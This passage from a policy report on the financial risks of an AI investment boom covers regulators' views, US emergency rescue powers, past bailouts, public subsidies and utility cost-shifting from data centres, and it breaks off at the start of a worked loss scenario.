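Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the most senior official to dismiss the danger. "I don't see a systemic problem," he told investors at a private conference in New York on 21 October, according to Hedgeweek's *Bessent dismisses systemic AI risks at private hedge fund investor gathering* (2026). He rejected the comparison with the dot-com bubble because the leading AI companies are profitable and their founders and executives own large stakes in them.

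These are weak reasons for his conclusion. Profits do protect the lenders to Microsoft or Alphabet, but OpenAI has never made any, and even some rich companies are running short of spare cash. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Meta's shares plunged that week after it spent more cash than its business brought in. Large personal stakes show that founders believe in their companies, but those stakes do not make the companies safe. Bear Stearns' former chief executive, James Cayne, held shares once worth about $1 billion and sold them for $61 million after the firm collapsed.

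The Fed provides better evidence for Bessent's view. Bank capital is near a record high, household debt is low relative to GDP, and fewer banks depend on deposits that are likely to leave in a panic. In November 2025, Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson also said the boom lacked the warning signs of the dot-com bubble, and his colleague Cook said its funding did not resemble the systemic risk that led to the last financial crisis. Both added that they would watch the industry's growing debt, which has risen a great deal since.

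Bessent is therefore probably right that AI losses alone would not bring down the large American banks. The evidence is much thinner for insurers and private funds. A deep recession could also do great harm even without a systemic failure.

### Links that outsiders cannot measure

The largest gap in the public data is within the Fed's $1 trillion total. Supervisors can examine individual bank loans, but the public total does not separate a safe loan to Microsoft from a risky one to a developer with a single tenant. It also does not show how much of the money lent to private credit funds ends up in AI.

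Some banks pay investors to take part of the risk on their loans, in deals known as synthetic risk transfers. A bank with $1 billion of data centre loans might pay a fund to absorb the first $80 million of losses. This protects the bank only if the fund can pay. If the fund borrowed its money from another bank, some of the loss could fall on that bank. The ECB examined banks' reliance on this protection in its November review.

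Private loans are also hard to value, because they rarely trade and fund managers usually estimate their prices. Two funds can hold parts of the same loan and report different values for it. If a data centre's tenant gets into financial difficulty, investors may not learn how much they have lost until the loan defaults or somebody has to sell it.

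## Which government powers could pass private losses to the public in a crisis?

American law gives officials strong powers to protect bank depositors and support whole credit markets, but few ways to rescue a single AI company. In 2010 the Federal Reserve lost the power to rescue an individual firm, as it had rescued AIG. It can still support the bonds of many large companies at once, as it did in 2020. A direct rescue of OpenAI or CoreWeave would probably need a new act of Congress, unless the president could justify it as national defence spending.

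| Power | What triggers it | Who decides | Whom it protects | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance | A bank fails | Bank regulators | Depositors, up to $250,000 each | A fund that banks pay into |
| Systemic risk exception | The cheapest way to close a bank would endanger the economy | The Treasury secretary, on the advice of the FDIC and the Fed | Usually depositors above the limit | The same fund, which then charges other banks |
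| Section 13(3) lending | "Unusual and exigent circumstances" | Five Fed governors and the Treasury secretary | Borrowers in a broad programme | The borrowers' collateral, then any Treasury money behind the programme |
| Orderly Liquidation Authority | A financial firm's bankruptcy would endanger the financial system | The Treasury secretary, usually on the advice of the FDIC and the Fed | The firm's customers and trading partners | Its shareholders and unsecured creditors |
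| State guaranty associations | A court orders the liquidation of an insolvent insurer | State courts and insurance commissioners | Policyholders, up to a limit | Other insurers |
| Federal pension insurance | An employer cannot support an underfunded pension plan | The federal pension insurer, sometimes with a bankruptcy court | Members of traditional company pensions, up to a limit | A fund that pension plans pay into |
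| Defense Production Act | The country lacks goods needed for national defence | The president | Suppliers of those goods | Taxpayers |
| A new act | Anything Congress chooses | Congress and the president | Anyone Congress chooses | Usually taxpayers |

### Silicon Valley Bank and the exception for uninsured deposits

When a bank fails, the FDIC normally has to choose the option that costs its insurance fund least, so customers with more than $250,000 may lose some of the excess. The systemic risk exception lets the FDIC bypass that rule, as the law firm Venable (2023) explains. Suppose a start-up had $10 million in a failed bank whose assets eventually covered 90% of uninsured deposits. The start-up would lose nothing under the exception, but under the normal rule it would lose $975,000 and might wait years for part of the rest.

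Officials used the exception for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank on 12 March 2023. In *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement*, Yellen, Powell and Gruenberg (2023) said that shareholders and some bondholders would not be protected and that taxpayers would bear no losses.

The law requires the FDIC to recover the cost of an exception from the banking industry. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) puts the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at the two banks at $16.7 billion. The FDIC charged 114 banking groups, each in proportion to its uninsured deposits above $5 billion, so most small banks paid nothing. In an FDIC example, a bank with $7.5 billion of uninsured deposits owed $840,000 a quarter. Such a bank would have paid about $6.6 million over the assessment's eight quarters.

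The banks' bill may still shrink. In August 2026 a judge rejected a $1.71 billion claim against the FDIC by the trust that succeeded Silicon Valley Bank's parent company (Stempel 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*). The FDIC had counted that claim as a loss. If the ruling becomes final and total losses fall below what the banks have paid, the banks will get credits against future premiums.

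Taxpayers bore no losses, as promised, but other banks' shareholders paid for a failure they had not caused, and some of those banks may have passed the cost on to customers. Taxpayers also took a risk, although the Treasury never had to pay. It pledged $25 billion to back a new Fed programme that lent to banks against the face value of their bonds, many of which had fallen in price.

In an AI crash, the exception could protect an AI company's cash in a failed bank, but not the company itself. A bank with many AI start-ups as customers could face a run if they stopped receiving funding and needed their deposits to pay staff. The Open Markets Institute describes a similar run at Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency firms that failed two days before Silicon Valley Bank.

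### What the Fed can still do in an emergency

Before 2010, section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let the Fed lend to almost any company in an emergency. Under the present text, published by the Federal Reserve, it can lend only if

- the programme is open to a broad group, rather than set up to save a single company
- the borrowers are not in insolvency proceedings and cannot get adequate credit from banks
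- the collateral is good enough to protect taxpayers from losses
- the Treasury secretary approves in advance

The Fed added stricter conditions in 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service's March 2020 overview, *Federal Reserve*, a programme must have at least five eligible borrowers, and each must have kept up its debt payments for 90 days. A healthy firm can no longer borrow to save a failing one, as JPMorgan did with Bear Stearns.

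Neither set of conditions limits borrowing to financial firms. A programme for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone would have exactly five eligible borrowers but would probably still break the rules, because a programme must aim to supply cash to a market or sector of the financial system. A programme for the whole corporate bond market would meet that test easily.

People disagree about how much these limits restrain the Fed. Jeb Hensarling, a former chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, argued that Congress had "tried but failed" to restrain it. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Fed in 2015, replied that further limits would in effect end its ability to act in a crisis. Some evidence supports Hensarling. The law allows the Fed to lend rather than to buy assets, but in both 2008 and 2020 it set up companies and lent them money to buy assets. The Fed could also change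 the five-borrower minimum, which is its own rule. The ban on programmes for a single company is firmer, because only Congress can remove it.

The Fed's emergency lending has been profitable so far. It peaked at $710 billion in November 2008, and the Fed earned more than $30 billion on it. But these programmes mainly helped firms that were short of cash. If AI companies had spent more on data centres than the centres could ever earn, a loan would only postpone their losses.

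### The corporate bond purchases of 2020

The closest model for supporting hyperscaler debt is the Fed's corporate bond buying during the pandemic. Between 20 February and 21 March 2020, the extra interest that investors demanded on BBB-rated bonds rose by 3.7 percentage points (Boyarchenko, Cox and colleagues, 2022, *The Primary and Secondary Corporate Credit Facilities*). Sound companies risked default because they could not sell new bonds to repay maturing ones. On 23 March, the Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds, which it had never done before.

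The Treasury committed $75 billion to absorb losses on two programmes, and loans from the Fed would allow them to buy up to $750 billion of bonds. One programme would buy new bonds directly from companies, and the other would buy existing bonds and bond funds from investors. If the bonds defaulted, the Treasury would lose its money before the Fed lost any.

Suppose such a programme bought $100 billion of bonds, backed by $10 billion from the Treasury. If a fifth of the bonds defaulted and paid back 40%, the loss would be $12 billion. The Treasury would lose its $10 billion and the Fed the other $2 billion. Taxpayers would eventually bear the Fed's share too, because it would reduce the profits the Fed normally hands to the Treasury.

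The Fed bought only $14 billion of bonds and funds, less than 2% of the maximum. No company used the programme for new bonds. Boyarchenko and colleagues found that the announcement strongly affected bond prices and restarted the sale of new bonds. They work for the New York Fed, which ran the programmes. Other emergency measures also helped at the same time. Still, investors had grown calmer before the first purchase in May. The Treasury got back its whole investment, plus 90% of the cash left over, according to the New York Fed's *Primary Market Corporate Credit Facility*.

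Critics objected to which companies benefited. *Freeloaders and the Fed*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, found that the purchases included nearly $20 million of Amazon bonds and $50.3 million of IBM bonds. Companies did not have to save jobs or limit payments to shareholders. Fed chair Jerome Powell said the Fed had bought the bonds of about 800 companies because it did not want to choose among them. This made the programme fairer to other borrowers, but it also helped companies that could easily borrow elsewhere.

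The 2020 terms would fit AI debt only partly:

- **Size.** The Fed could hold at most $11.25 billion of any one company's debt. For the five large hyperscalers together, that is about $56 billion, at most a quarter of the bonds analysts expected them to sell in 2026.
- **Maturity.** Individual bonds had to mature within five years, which would exclude much of the money borrowed for data centres.
- **Ratings.** A company generally needed an investment-grade rating on the day before the announcement. If Oracle lost that rating a week earlier, it would be excluded. If it lost the rating a week later, it could still qualify, as long as it had not fallen too far.
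- **Special purpose vehicles.** The Fed relied on the issuer's own rating rather than on guarantees, but the bonds for Meta's Louisiana campus owe much of their high rating to Meta's promises.

The Fed could offer more generous terms next time, but it might lack the money to cover losses. In December 2020 Congress closed the programmes, took back $429 billion set aside for emergency lending and barred the Treasury from using its standing emergency fund to back the same programmes again. Repeating them would probably require a new law, a different design or a Fed willing to rely on collateral alone.

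### Failing financial firms, insurers and pension plans

Congress took away the Fed's power to lend to single firms and in exchange created a way to close large financial companies outside ordinary bankruptcy (Federal Reserve, 2015). Under this Orderly Liquidation Authority, the FDIC takes over the firm, removes the managers responsible for its failure and keeps its essential business running. The FDIC can at first borrow from the Treasury up to 10% of the value of the firm's assets, or $20 billion for a firm with $200 billion of assets.

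If selling the firm's assets does not raise enough to repay the Treasury, the FDIC must charge other large financial companies. The law forbids any loss to taxpayers. But nobody has used the authority, so it is unclear whether officials would impose losses on creditors during a panic. The authority might apply to a large private credit manager that failed because of AI losses. It would not cover OpenAI or Nvidia, because a company qualifies only if at least 85% of its revenue comes from financial activities.

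State law governs the failure of life insurers, and policyholders depend on their state's guaranty association. Associations typically cover annuities up to $250,000, so a retiree with a $400,000 annuity could lose part of the remaining $150,000. The associations raise the money after a failure by charging other insurers in the state. Many states cap the yearly charge at 2% of premiums, so an association might need years to pay for a very large failure.

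Most states then let insurers subtract some or all of these charges from their state taxes, often over five years. Suppose insurers pay $10 billion in charges and take $2 billion off their taxes in each of the next five years. At an interest rate of 5%, those credits are worth about $8.7 billion when the insurers pay. State taxpayers would bear most of the cost without any legislature having voted for a rescue.

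The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation insures traditional pensions at private companies. For plans with a single employer, it guaranteed up to about $89,000 a year for a person who retired at 65 from a plan that failed in 2025. Premiums from pension plans and the assets of failed plans pay for the guarantee, and the federal government is not legally liable if the money runs out. Even so, Congress voted in 2021 to use taxpayers' money to rescue failing plans that covered workers at several companies. One of them, the Central States fund, received about $36 billion. Workers with individual retirement accounts are the most exposed to AI shares, and they have no such insurance against falling prices.

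### Defence money for AI companies

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government its most direct way to help an AI company under present law. It lets the president make loans, guarantee them or promise to buy goods needed for national defence that industry would not otherwise supply in time. In July 2025, for example, the Defense Department used the act to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and promised it a minimum price for some of its output.

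The government could similarly promise to buy computing power from a neocloud, which could then borrow against the contract. This might save the company without anyone calling it a bailout. But under the Defense Production Act, the president cannot guarantee a loan just to prevent a bankruptcy without certifying to Congress that the bankruptcy would seriously harm defence production. Congress must also fund the act and periodically renew its main powers. The $400 million the government invested in MP Materials would have paid for about 1.5% of Meta's Louisiana campus.

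### Rescues of carmakers and airlines

Congress has usually had to pass a special law to rescue a company outside finance. It refused to help the Penn Central railroad in 1970, but the next year it approved $250 million of loan guarantees for the aircraft maker Lockheed because the company was important to national defence.

| Rescue | Public support | Main terms | Result for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
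| Chrysler, 1979 | Up to $1.5 billion of loan guarantees, of which Chrysler used $1.2 billion | About $2 billion of concessions and aid from workers, lenders and others | Gain of $311 million from share rights |
| Airlines, 2001 | Up to $5 billion of grants and $10 billion of loan guarantees | Limits on executive pay; fees and often share rights for guarantees | Grants of about $4.6 billion, never repaid; small gain on guarantees |
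| General Motors and Chrysler, 2009 | About $80 billion, including aid to their finance companies | Bankruptcy, with heavy losses for shareholders and many creditors | Loss of about $12 billion |

Before the government took any risk in the Chrysler deal, workers accepted lower pay and lenders eased their terms, which gave the company a better chance of repaying its loans. The airlines gave up much less in exchange for their grants. According to the Open Markets Institute, some of the 2001 money went to helicopter companies that carried oil workers, and four large airlines still went bankrupt within four years. The airlines had a better claim to be innocent victims than AI companies would, because the government had closed the airspace after a terrorist attack.

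The 2009 rescue of the carmakers shows how far officials can stretch an existing law. After a separate bill for the companies failed in the Senate in December 2008, the Bush administration turned to TARP, although Congress had meant it mainly for financial firms. The law let the Treasury buy mortgages and "any other financial instrument" it considered necessary for market stability, according to the text on GovInfo. The Treasury's power to make new commitments under that law ended in 2010, so it could not use TARP for AI companies.

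Public money kept General Motors making cars during its bankruptcy but did not fully protect its bondholders. They were owed roughly $27 billion and received 10% of the new company, plus rights to buy more, while the Treasury took about 61%.

### Which AI companies could get help now

| Who is in trouble | Possible under present law | Would need a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler with a good credit rating | Fed support for its bonds, within a broad programme | A Fed loan or Treasury guarantee for that company alone |
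| Neocloud such as CoreWeave | Defence contracts or loans; perhaps a broad Fed programme for riskier borrowers | A general rescue from bankruptcy |
| AI developer such as OpenAI | Defence contracts or loans; full protection of its deposits in a failed bank | Cash or guarantees to cover its losses |
| Data centre SPV | Fed loans to investors who buy its highly rated debt | A Treasury guarantee of that debt |
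| Bank with large AI losses | Fed loans and protection of all deposits | A broad guarantee of new bank debt |
| Life insurer or private credit fund | State cover for policyholders; orderly liquidation of a large financial firm | A federal guarantee for policyholders or investors |

In 2008 and 2020, the Fed ran a programme that lent to buyers of highly rated securities backed by car loans, student loans and similar debts. Its ability to support data centre SPVs would depend on this programme. The Fed could add data centre debt to the types of debt covered if it judged the collateral safe enough.

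Congress must now pass a joint resolution before the FDIC can offer a broad guarantee of bank debt like the one it offered in 2008. The federal code, as reproduced by Justia, bars the FDIC from using the systemic risk exception for that purpose.

### How British and European rules differ

Over the same weekend in March 2023, the Bank of England arranged the sale of Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1, without extending deposit insurance. All depositors kept their money, and taxpayers paid nothing. British deposit insurance now covers up to £120,000 per customer at each bank. The same scheme, funded by levies on financial firms, usually covers life insurance and annuities in full, so a British pensioner with a large annuity has more protection than an American one.

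In the European Union, a government that wants to rescue a failing company normally needs the European Commission's approval. The company must usually present a restructuring plan and contribute to the cost, and it normally cannot get such aid again for ten years. Support for bonds is easier to arrange. The ECB began buying corporate bonds in 2016 as part of ordinary monetary policy, without having to declare an emergency. It bought only bonds from issuers based in the euro area, so euro bonds sold directly by an American parent company would not have qualified.

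## What public money is at risk even without a rescue?

Even without a rescue, which would require emergency powers, the public already bears part of the risk of the AI boom. States and counties give up tax revenue to attract data centres. The federal government lends to power companies that serve them and owns shares in a chip maker. Electricity customers may have to pay for lines and power stations built for data centres that close early.

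These arrangements carry different risks. A subsidy costs the public money even if AI succeeds. A contingent liability costs money only if something goes wrong, and an investment can make a profit or a loss.

| Arrangement | Kind of exposure | Who bears it | When the public loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and local tax breaks | Subsidy | State and local taxpayers | Every year the break applies |
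| Federal write-offs and chip credits | Subsidy | Federal taxpayers | When companies claim them |
| Federal loan guarantees | Contingent liability | Federal taxpayers | If the borrower defaults |
| Direct federal loans | Investment that earns only interest | Federal taxpayers | If the borrower defaults |
| Government shareholdings | Investment | Federal taxpayers | If the shares fall below what the government paid |
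| Lines and power stations built for data centres | Contingent liability | Ratepayers | If the data centre leaves before it has paid for them |

### State and local tax breaks

Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres and exempts their servers and other equipment from sales tax. The exemption cost about $928 million in the 2023 financial year and about $1.6 billion in 2025. The cost can continue long after a building opens, because the exemption also covers replacement chips.

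Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would otherwise have gone elsewhere. That is a good reason for Virginia to offer the exemption, but it does little to justify such exemptions nationally, because much of the investment would have gone to another state. Even in Virginia, the auditors found that the extra activity brought back only part of the lost tax.

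Counties often give up property tax too. In 2023 Morrow County, Oregon, approved tax breaks worth about $1 billion over 15 years for five Amazon data centres.

An AI crash would slow the growth of these subsidies, since companies would buy less equipment, but it would hurt places that depend on the taxes data centres do pay. Virginia's auditors found that data centres provided as much as 31% of one local government's revenue. *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Working Families Will Pay the Price*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, warns that cities and counties that borrowed to attract data centres would have to cut schools and transport to repay the debt. If the developer paid for the roads and water pipes instead, its departure would leave the county with less revenue but no extra debt.

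### Federal write-offs and chip credits

Under a July 2025 law, companies can deduct the whole cost of equipment such as servers from their taxable profits in the first year. A company that buys $100 million of chips and pays tax at 21% saves $21 million immediately. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, starting now, it would save $4.2 million a year. The total is the same, but at an interest rate of 8% the slower savings are worth only about $18.1 million today. The immediate write-off is worth an extra $2.9 million, or about 3% of the price of the chips.

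Only part of the $21 million is a subsidy, because the company would have deducted the cost eventually, so critics who count all of it exaggerate. Congress's tax estimators still expect the change to cost about $363 billion over ten years across all industries. The write-off helps hyperscalers most, because a company with no taxable profit, such as OpenAI, has no tax bill to reduce yet.

The credit for building chip factories is more generous. It was 25% of the cost until the 2025 law raised it to 35%, and the government pays it in cash if a company owes too little tax to use it. Intel said in 2024 that it expected to claim up to 25% of more than $100 billion of planned investment. That could come to $25 billion, about three times the $7.86 billion direct grant the government awarded it. Taxpayers would already have paid for the credit if demand for AI chips collapsed after the factories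 opened.

### Federal loans for power companies

In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity for 20 years to match the power its data centres use. Constellation has guaranteed the loan, so the government would probably lose money only if the whole company got into financial trouble. If Microsoft stopped paying, Constellation could sell the electricity to others, though perhaps at a lower price.

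A month earlier, the department had guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by American Electric Power (AEP) to rebuild about 5,000 miles of power lines, partly to meet demand from data centres. If AEP had a 5% chance of defaulting and the government recovered 60% of the money after a default, the expected loss would be $32 million. The government could lose at most the full $1.6 billion, but AEP's lines also serve millions of customers other than data centres, who would keep paying their bills.

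Earlier loans from the same office had very different results. The solar company Solyndra received a $535 million guarantee in 2009 and went bankrupt two years later, and the government lost most of the money. Tesla borrowed $465 million in 2010 and repaid it nine years early. Taxpayers earned interest on that loan but did not share in Tesla's large later gains.

### Government shareholdings

A shareholding lets taxpayers share in such gains. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. The money came from grants it had awarded to Intel but not yet paid.

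At the end of 2025 Intel's shares traded at about $37, so the government's stake was worth about $16 billion, a gain of roughly $7 billion. If the price fell to $10, the stake would be worth $4.3 billion and the government would have lost about $4.5 billion. Taxpayers would still be better off than if they had received nothing in return for the grants.

By autumn 2026 there was talk of the government taking stakes in AI companies. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objected that these would concentrate even more power in Washington. The word "eyes" in the title indicates interest but not an offer, and it leaves open which companies would take part, how large the stakes would be and whether the government would pay for them.

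In his best-documented proposal, from May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested a tax that might take about 3% of the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. That October, Anthropic listed national funds with stakes in AI among policies worth studying in case AI severely disrupted the economy. Neither idea is a request for a rescue, and under the tax the public would share in the industry's revenue without buying anything. It is unclear whether Trump or Amodei has since proposed terms for a stake in Anthropic itself.

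How much the public could lose on a government stake would depend on the terms. At the $1.414 trillion valuation of Anthropic's stock market debut, a 5% stake would cost about $71 billion. Taxpayers would lose about $28 billion if the shares then fell by 40%, and gain about $71 billion if they doubled. If the company gave the government the shares in return for a grant or contract it would have received anyway, the public would have much less to lose. In either case, the government would have a new reason to rescue the company, because its failure would wipe out a public investment.

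### China's state funds

China's government has invested in chips and AI on a much larger scale. The third phase of its main chip fund, set up in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) from investors including the finance ministry, state companies and six large state-owned banks. In January 2025, the fund helped set up a 60 billion yuan fund to invest in AI.

These are investments, so the Chinese state shares in the profits when a chip maker succeeds. But local governments have lost money on failed projects. In Wuhan, a district government backed Hongxin, a chip factory with a planned cost of about 128 billion yuan. The local authorities took over the company in 2020 when it ran out of money, and closed it the next year before it had begun production.

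The 2026 slump in Chinese technology shares would have reduced the value of many state holdings. State banks also put money into the chip fund, so the Chinese public is exposed both as an investor and as the banks' main owner.

### How a closed data centre can raise other people's bills

When an American electricity company builds a power line, regulators usually let it recover the cost from customers over several decades, plus a return for its investors. A data centre can lower other customers' bills while it operates, because it pays part of the grid's fixed costs. If it closes early, any unrecovered cost of the equipment built for it still has to be paid.

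Suppose a utility spends $400 million on lines and a substation for one data centre. It recovers the cost evenly over 30 years and earns 8% a year on whatever it has not yet recovered. The data centre pays these charges in full for five years and then closes, and nobody else needs the equipment. The unrecovered cost is

B = 400 × (1 − 5/30) = $333 million

and the charge for the next year is

400/30 + 0.08 × 333 = $40 million

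If regulators let the utility collect all of this from its other customers, and there are a million of them, each pays an extra $40 in the first year after the closure. The charge then falls slowly over the remaining 25 years.

A minimum-payment tariff makes a data centre keep paying for a set period even if it uses less power than it signed up for. Ohio's regulator approved one for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centres that need more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, including up to four years of building up to full use. They must also show that they can afford the commitment, and must pay an exit fee if they cancel.

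Suppose that the data centre in the example had signed a 12-year contract and reached full use at once. After closing, it would owe 85% of the charges for seven more years. When the contract ended, the utility would still have $240 million to recover. Discounted at 8%, the remaining payments are worth

0.85 × (333 − 240/1.08⁷) = $164 million

on the day of the closure. The tariff therefore cuts the cost to other customers by about half, to $169 million. Each of them pays only $6 in the first year, but about $33 in the first year after the contract expires.

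| Contract with the data centre | Paid by its owner after closure | Left for other customers |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum payment | Nothing | $333 million |
| 85% minimum for 12 years; the owner keeps paying | $164 million | $169 million |
| The same, but the owner is bankrupt and had deposited $60 million as security | $60 million | $273 million |
| Owner paid the full construction cost in advance | Nothing | Nothing |

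The third row shows why the tenant's finances matter as much as the tariff. A hyperscaler would probably keep paying for a data centre it had closed, but a bankrupt neocloud might pay little beyond its deposit. The utility's other customers would pay less if a new company took over the site or regulators made its shareholders absorb some of the loss.

Tariffs can also prevent stranded costs by discouraging speculative projects. After the Ohio ruling, data centres' requests for power in AEP Ohio's area fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the missing projects may have moved to places with easier terms.

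Other states have adopted similar rules. The number of tariffs for large customers has risen sharply since early 2025, and these tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments and exit fees, according to *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026).

### Power stations are harder to protect against

AEP Ohio's tariff covers the wires. The utility doesn't own power stations, which can cost far more. In Louisiana, regulators allowed Entergy to build three gas-fired power stations for about $3.2 billion to supply Meta's Hyperion campus. Meta's electricity contract lasts 15 years, but such plants normally run for at least 30. If Entergy recovers the cost evenly over 30 years, about $1.6 billion will still be unrecovered when the contract ends.

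That sum is a contingent liability for Entergy's other customers. They might lose nothing if Meta renews or Entergy uses the plants to replace older ones. Meta's residual value guarantee to its bondholders does not protect these customers, because it covers the campus rather than the power stations.

In states where power companies compete, customers can pay more even if every data centre succeeds. PJM runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and holds auctions to make sure there will be enough power stations. Its independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion bill for 2025–26 to existing and expected demand from data centres. Because the auctions rely on forecasts, customers can pay for capacity to meet demand that never arrives.

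The federal Energy Department wants the grid operator PJM to record whether each large project opens, shrinks or is cancelled. The department argues that this would help charge the cost of new power stations to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). But a cancelled project may have no owner left who can pay that cost.

### What the new permitting law requires of data centres

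President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026 (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The law speeds up permits for solar farms, power lines and pipelines, narrows environmental reviews, limits lawsuits and makes it harder for a president to withdraw a permit. The House passed it 249 to 176, with most Democrats opposed (Blum, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, 2026).

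In return, the law is meant to protect other electricity customers. Its sponsors say it makes data centres pay "all of their associated transmission costs", meaning the costs of carrying electricity over long distances (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*). States may use the money to lower other customers' rates, and utilities must report separately how much electricity they sell to data centres (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*).

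The protection is in Section 2107, which has two parts, one much stronger than the other. The first gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the national regulator, clear steps and deadlines for dealing with transmission costs. But transmission makes up only about 15% of a retail electricity bill, as *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* (Kircher and Cha, 2026) notes. For the other 85%, which includes power stations and local wires, the second part mostly sets out voluntary steps for states. Customers in a state with a weak regulator may therefore get little help with most of their bill.

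Kircher and Cha, two academics who opposed the bill, add that Section 2107 covers electricity but not gas. If a utility extends a pipeline to a data centre, its other gas customers may have to share the cost. Higher grid charges could also push developers to burn gas at their own sites. That would increase pollution but leave less grid equipment for other customers to pay for if the data centre closed.

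A larger estimate favours the law's supporters. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimate that utilities could collect $55 billion of transmission costs from data centres under the law, $35 billion more than under earlier policy. The authors work for Grid Strategies, a power consultancy, and the philanthropy Arnold Ventures supported their paper. Edwards reports that, according to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the law's sponsors, the estimate covers ten years.

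The gain for each household is small. Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills*, model the law's main provisions together and find that the average household's bill would be $41 to $66 lower in 2035, after inflation. Households would save a total of $36 billion to $56 billion by 2035. The estimate assumes that the rules stop costs from shifting to other customers, which Kircher and Cha doubt. Some of the savings also come from cheaper power lines and pipelines.

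Both estimates depend on data centres being built and their operators paying the bills. Kolus and colleagues expect data centres to cause 61% to 70% of the growth in electricity demand between 2025 and 2035. If an AI crash cut that growth sharply, utilities would collect much less than $55 billion but would still have to pay for any lines already built. Protection if data centres closed early would therefore probably still depend on state tariffs like Ohio's.

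Another bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would go beyond transmission. The House passed it by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026. It calls for rates that recover the full extra cost of upgrades from large customers, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026). But states would only have to consider adopting that standard, as NACo's *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act* explains. Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) reports that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" a change that states had already begun.

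Seven technology companies have also signed a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge backed by the Trump administration, according to JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development*. A summary of a separate grid bill from the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources called developers' offers to pay for upgrades "just a promise". That criticism is fair because a company in financial trouble would probably drop a voluntary payment before a contractual one.

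### Is the permitting law a bailout?

In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) accept that the law does not explicitly charge taxpayers for a rescue. Borrowing Cheryl Block's term, they call the law a covert bailout and see it as part of a wider effort to shield the industry from market discipline.

The charge is weak by Block's own test, which requires an intention to save a distressed enterprise. The sponsors introduced the bill on 30 September, a week before American shares reached a record. It also covers wind farms, pipelines and public transport. The bill is better described as deregulation that benefits many companies, including AI companies.

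Heinrich answers such critics by saying that the law will "make data centers pay their fair share". Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) defends the law on similar grounds, and the paper's full title denies that the bill favours data centres. Some supporters went further and said that the law would not help data centres at all. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects both that claim and the idea that the law is purely a gift to the industry. This middle position is the most convincing, because the law eases the power shortage that is the main obstacle to new data centres, but also charges them more for the grid.

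Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's argument about financial rules is stronger. In summer 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, indicated that some data centre debt would be exempt from important securitisation rules. The exemption makes risky debt easier to sell to the funds and insurers that manage people's savings, although it commits no public money.

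The permitting law could make some AI debts safer and others riskier. Delays in getting power led Oracle to send its notice about Project Jupiter, and faster permits would help similar projects open on time and start earning money. But if many more data centres open, the shortage of computing power could end sooner, and that shortage protects lenders with claims on older chips. Utilities would also have built more power lines, leaving their other customers with more to pay for if demand then fell.

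## How much could the public lose?

If American share prices fell by half, households could lose about $25 trillion. The Treasury could lose about $1.5 trillion over three years even if it rescued nobody, because people with smaller gains and lower wages pay less tax. Rescuing banks and insurers from bad AI debts might add $36 billion to $720 billion. These amounts come from three worked cases, which are illustrations rather than forecasts. Economists expect a bust to hurt but disagree about how much, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026).

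### Case 1: share prices halve and lenders get their money back

A fall of about half in the S&P 500 would be severe, but it happened after the dot-com peak. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (2026), by Atlanta Fed economists Mitra and Rapach, uses a fall of that size as the worst of three scenarios. The other two are falls of 25% and 35%.

American households held about $51 trillion in shares and mutual funds in mid-2025, according to Econbrowser's *What If?*. Their loss is

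51 × 0.5 = $25.5 trillion

The true figure could be higher, because share prices have risen since then and the total leaves out most shares held through workplace pension funds. It could also be lower, because some mutual funds own bonds. Apart from its stake in Intel, the Treasury owns few shares and loses nothing directly.

### Case 2: a fifth of AI debt defaults and investors absorb the loss

The second case adds defaults to the same fall in share prices. It needs three inputs, and the third case needs two more.

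| Input | Central value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI debt outstanding, D | $1.5 trillion | The Fed's $1.1 trillion of public debt, plus an assumed $0.4 trillion of private loans |
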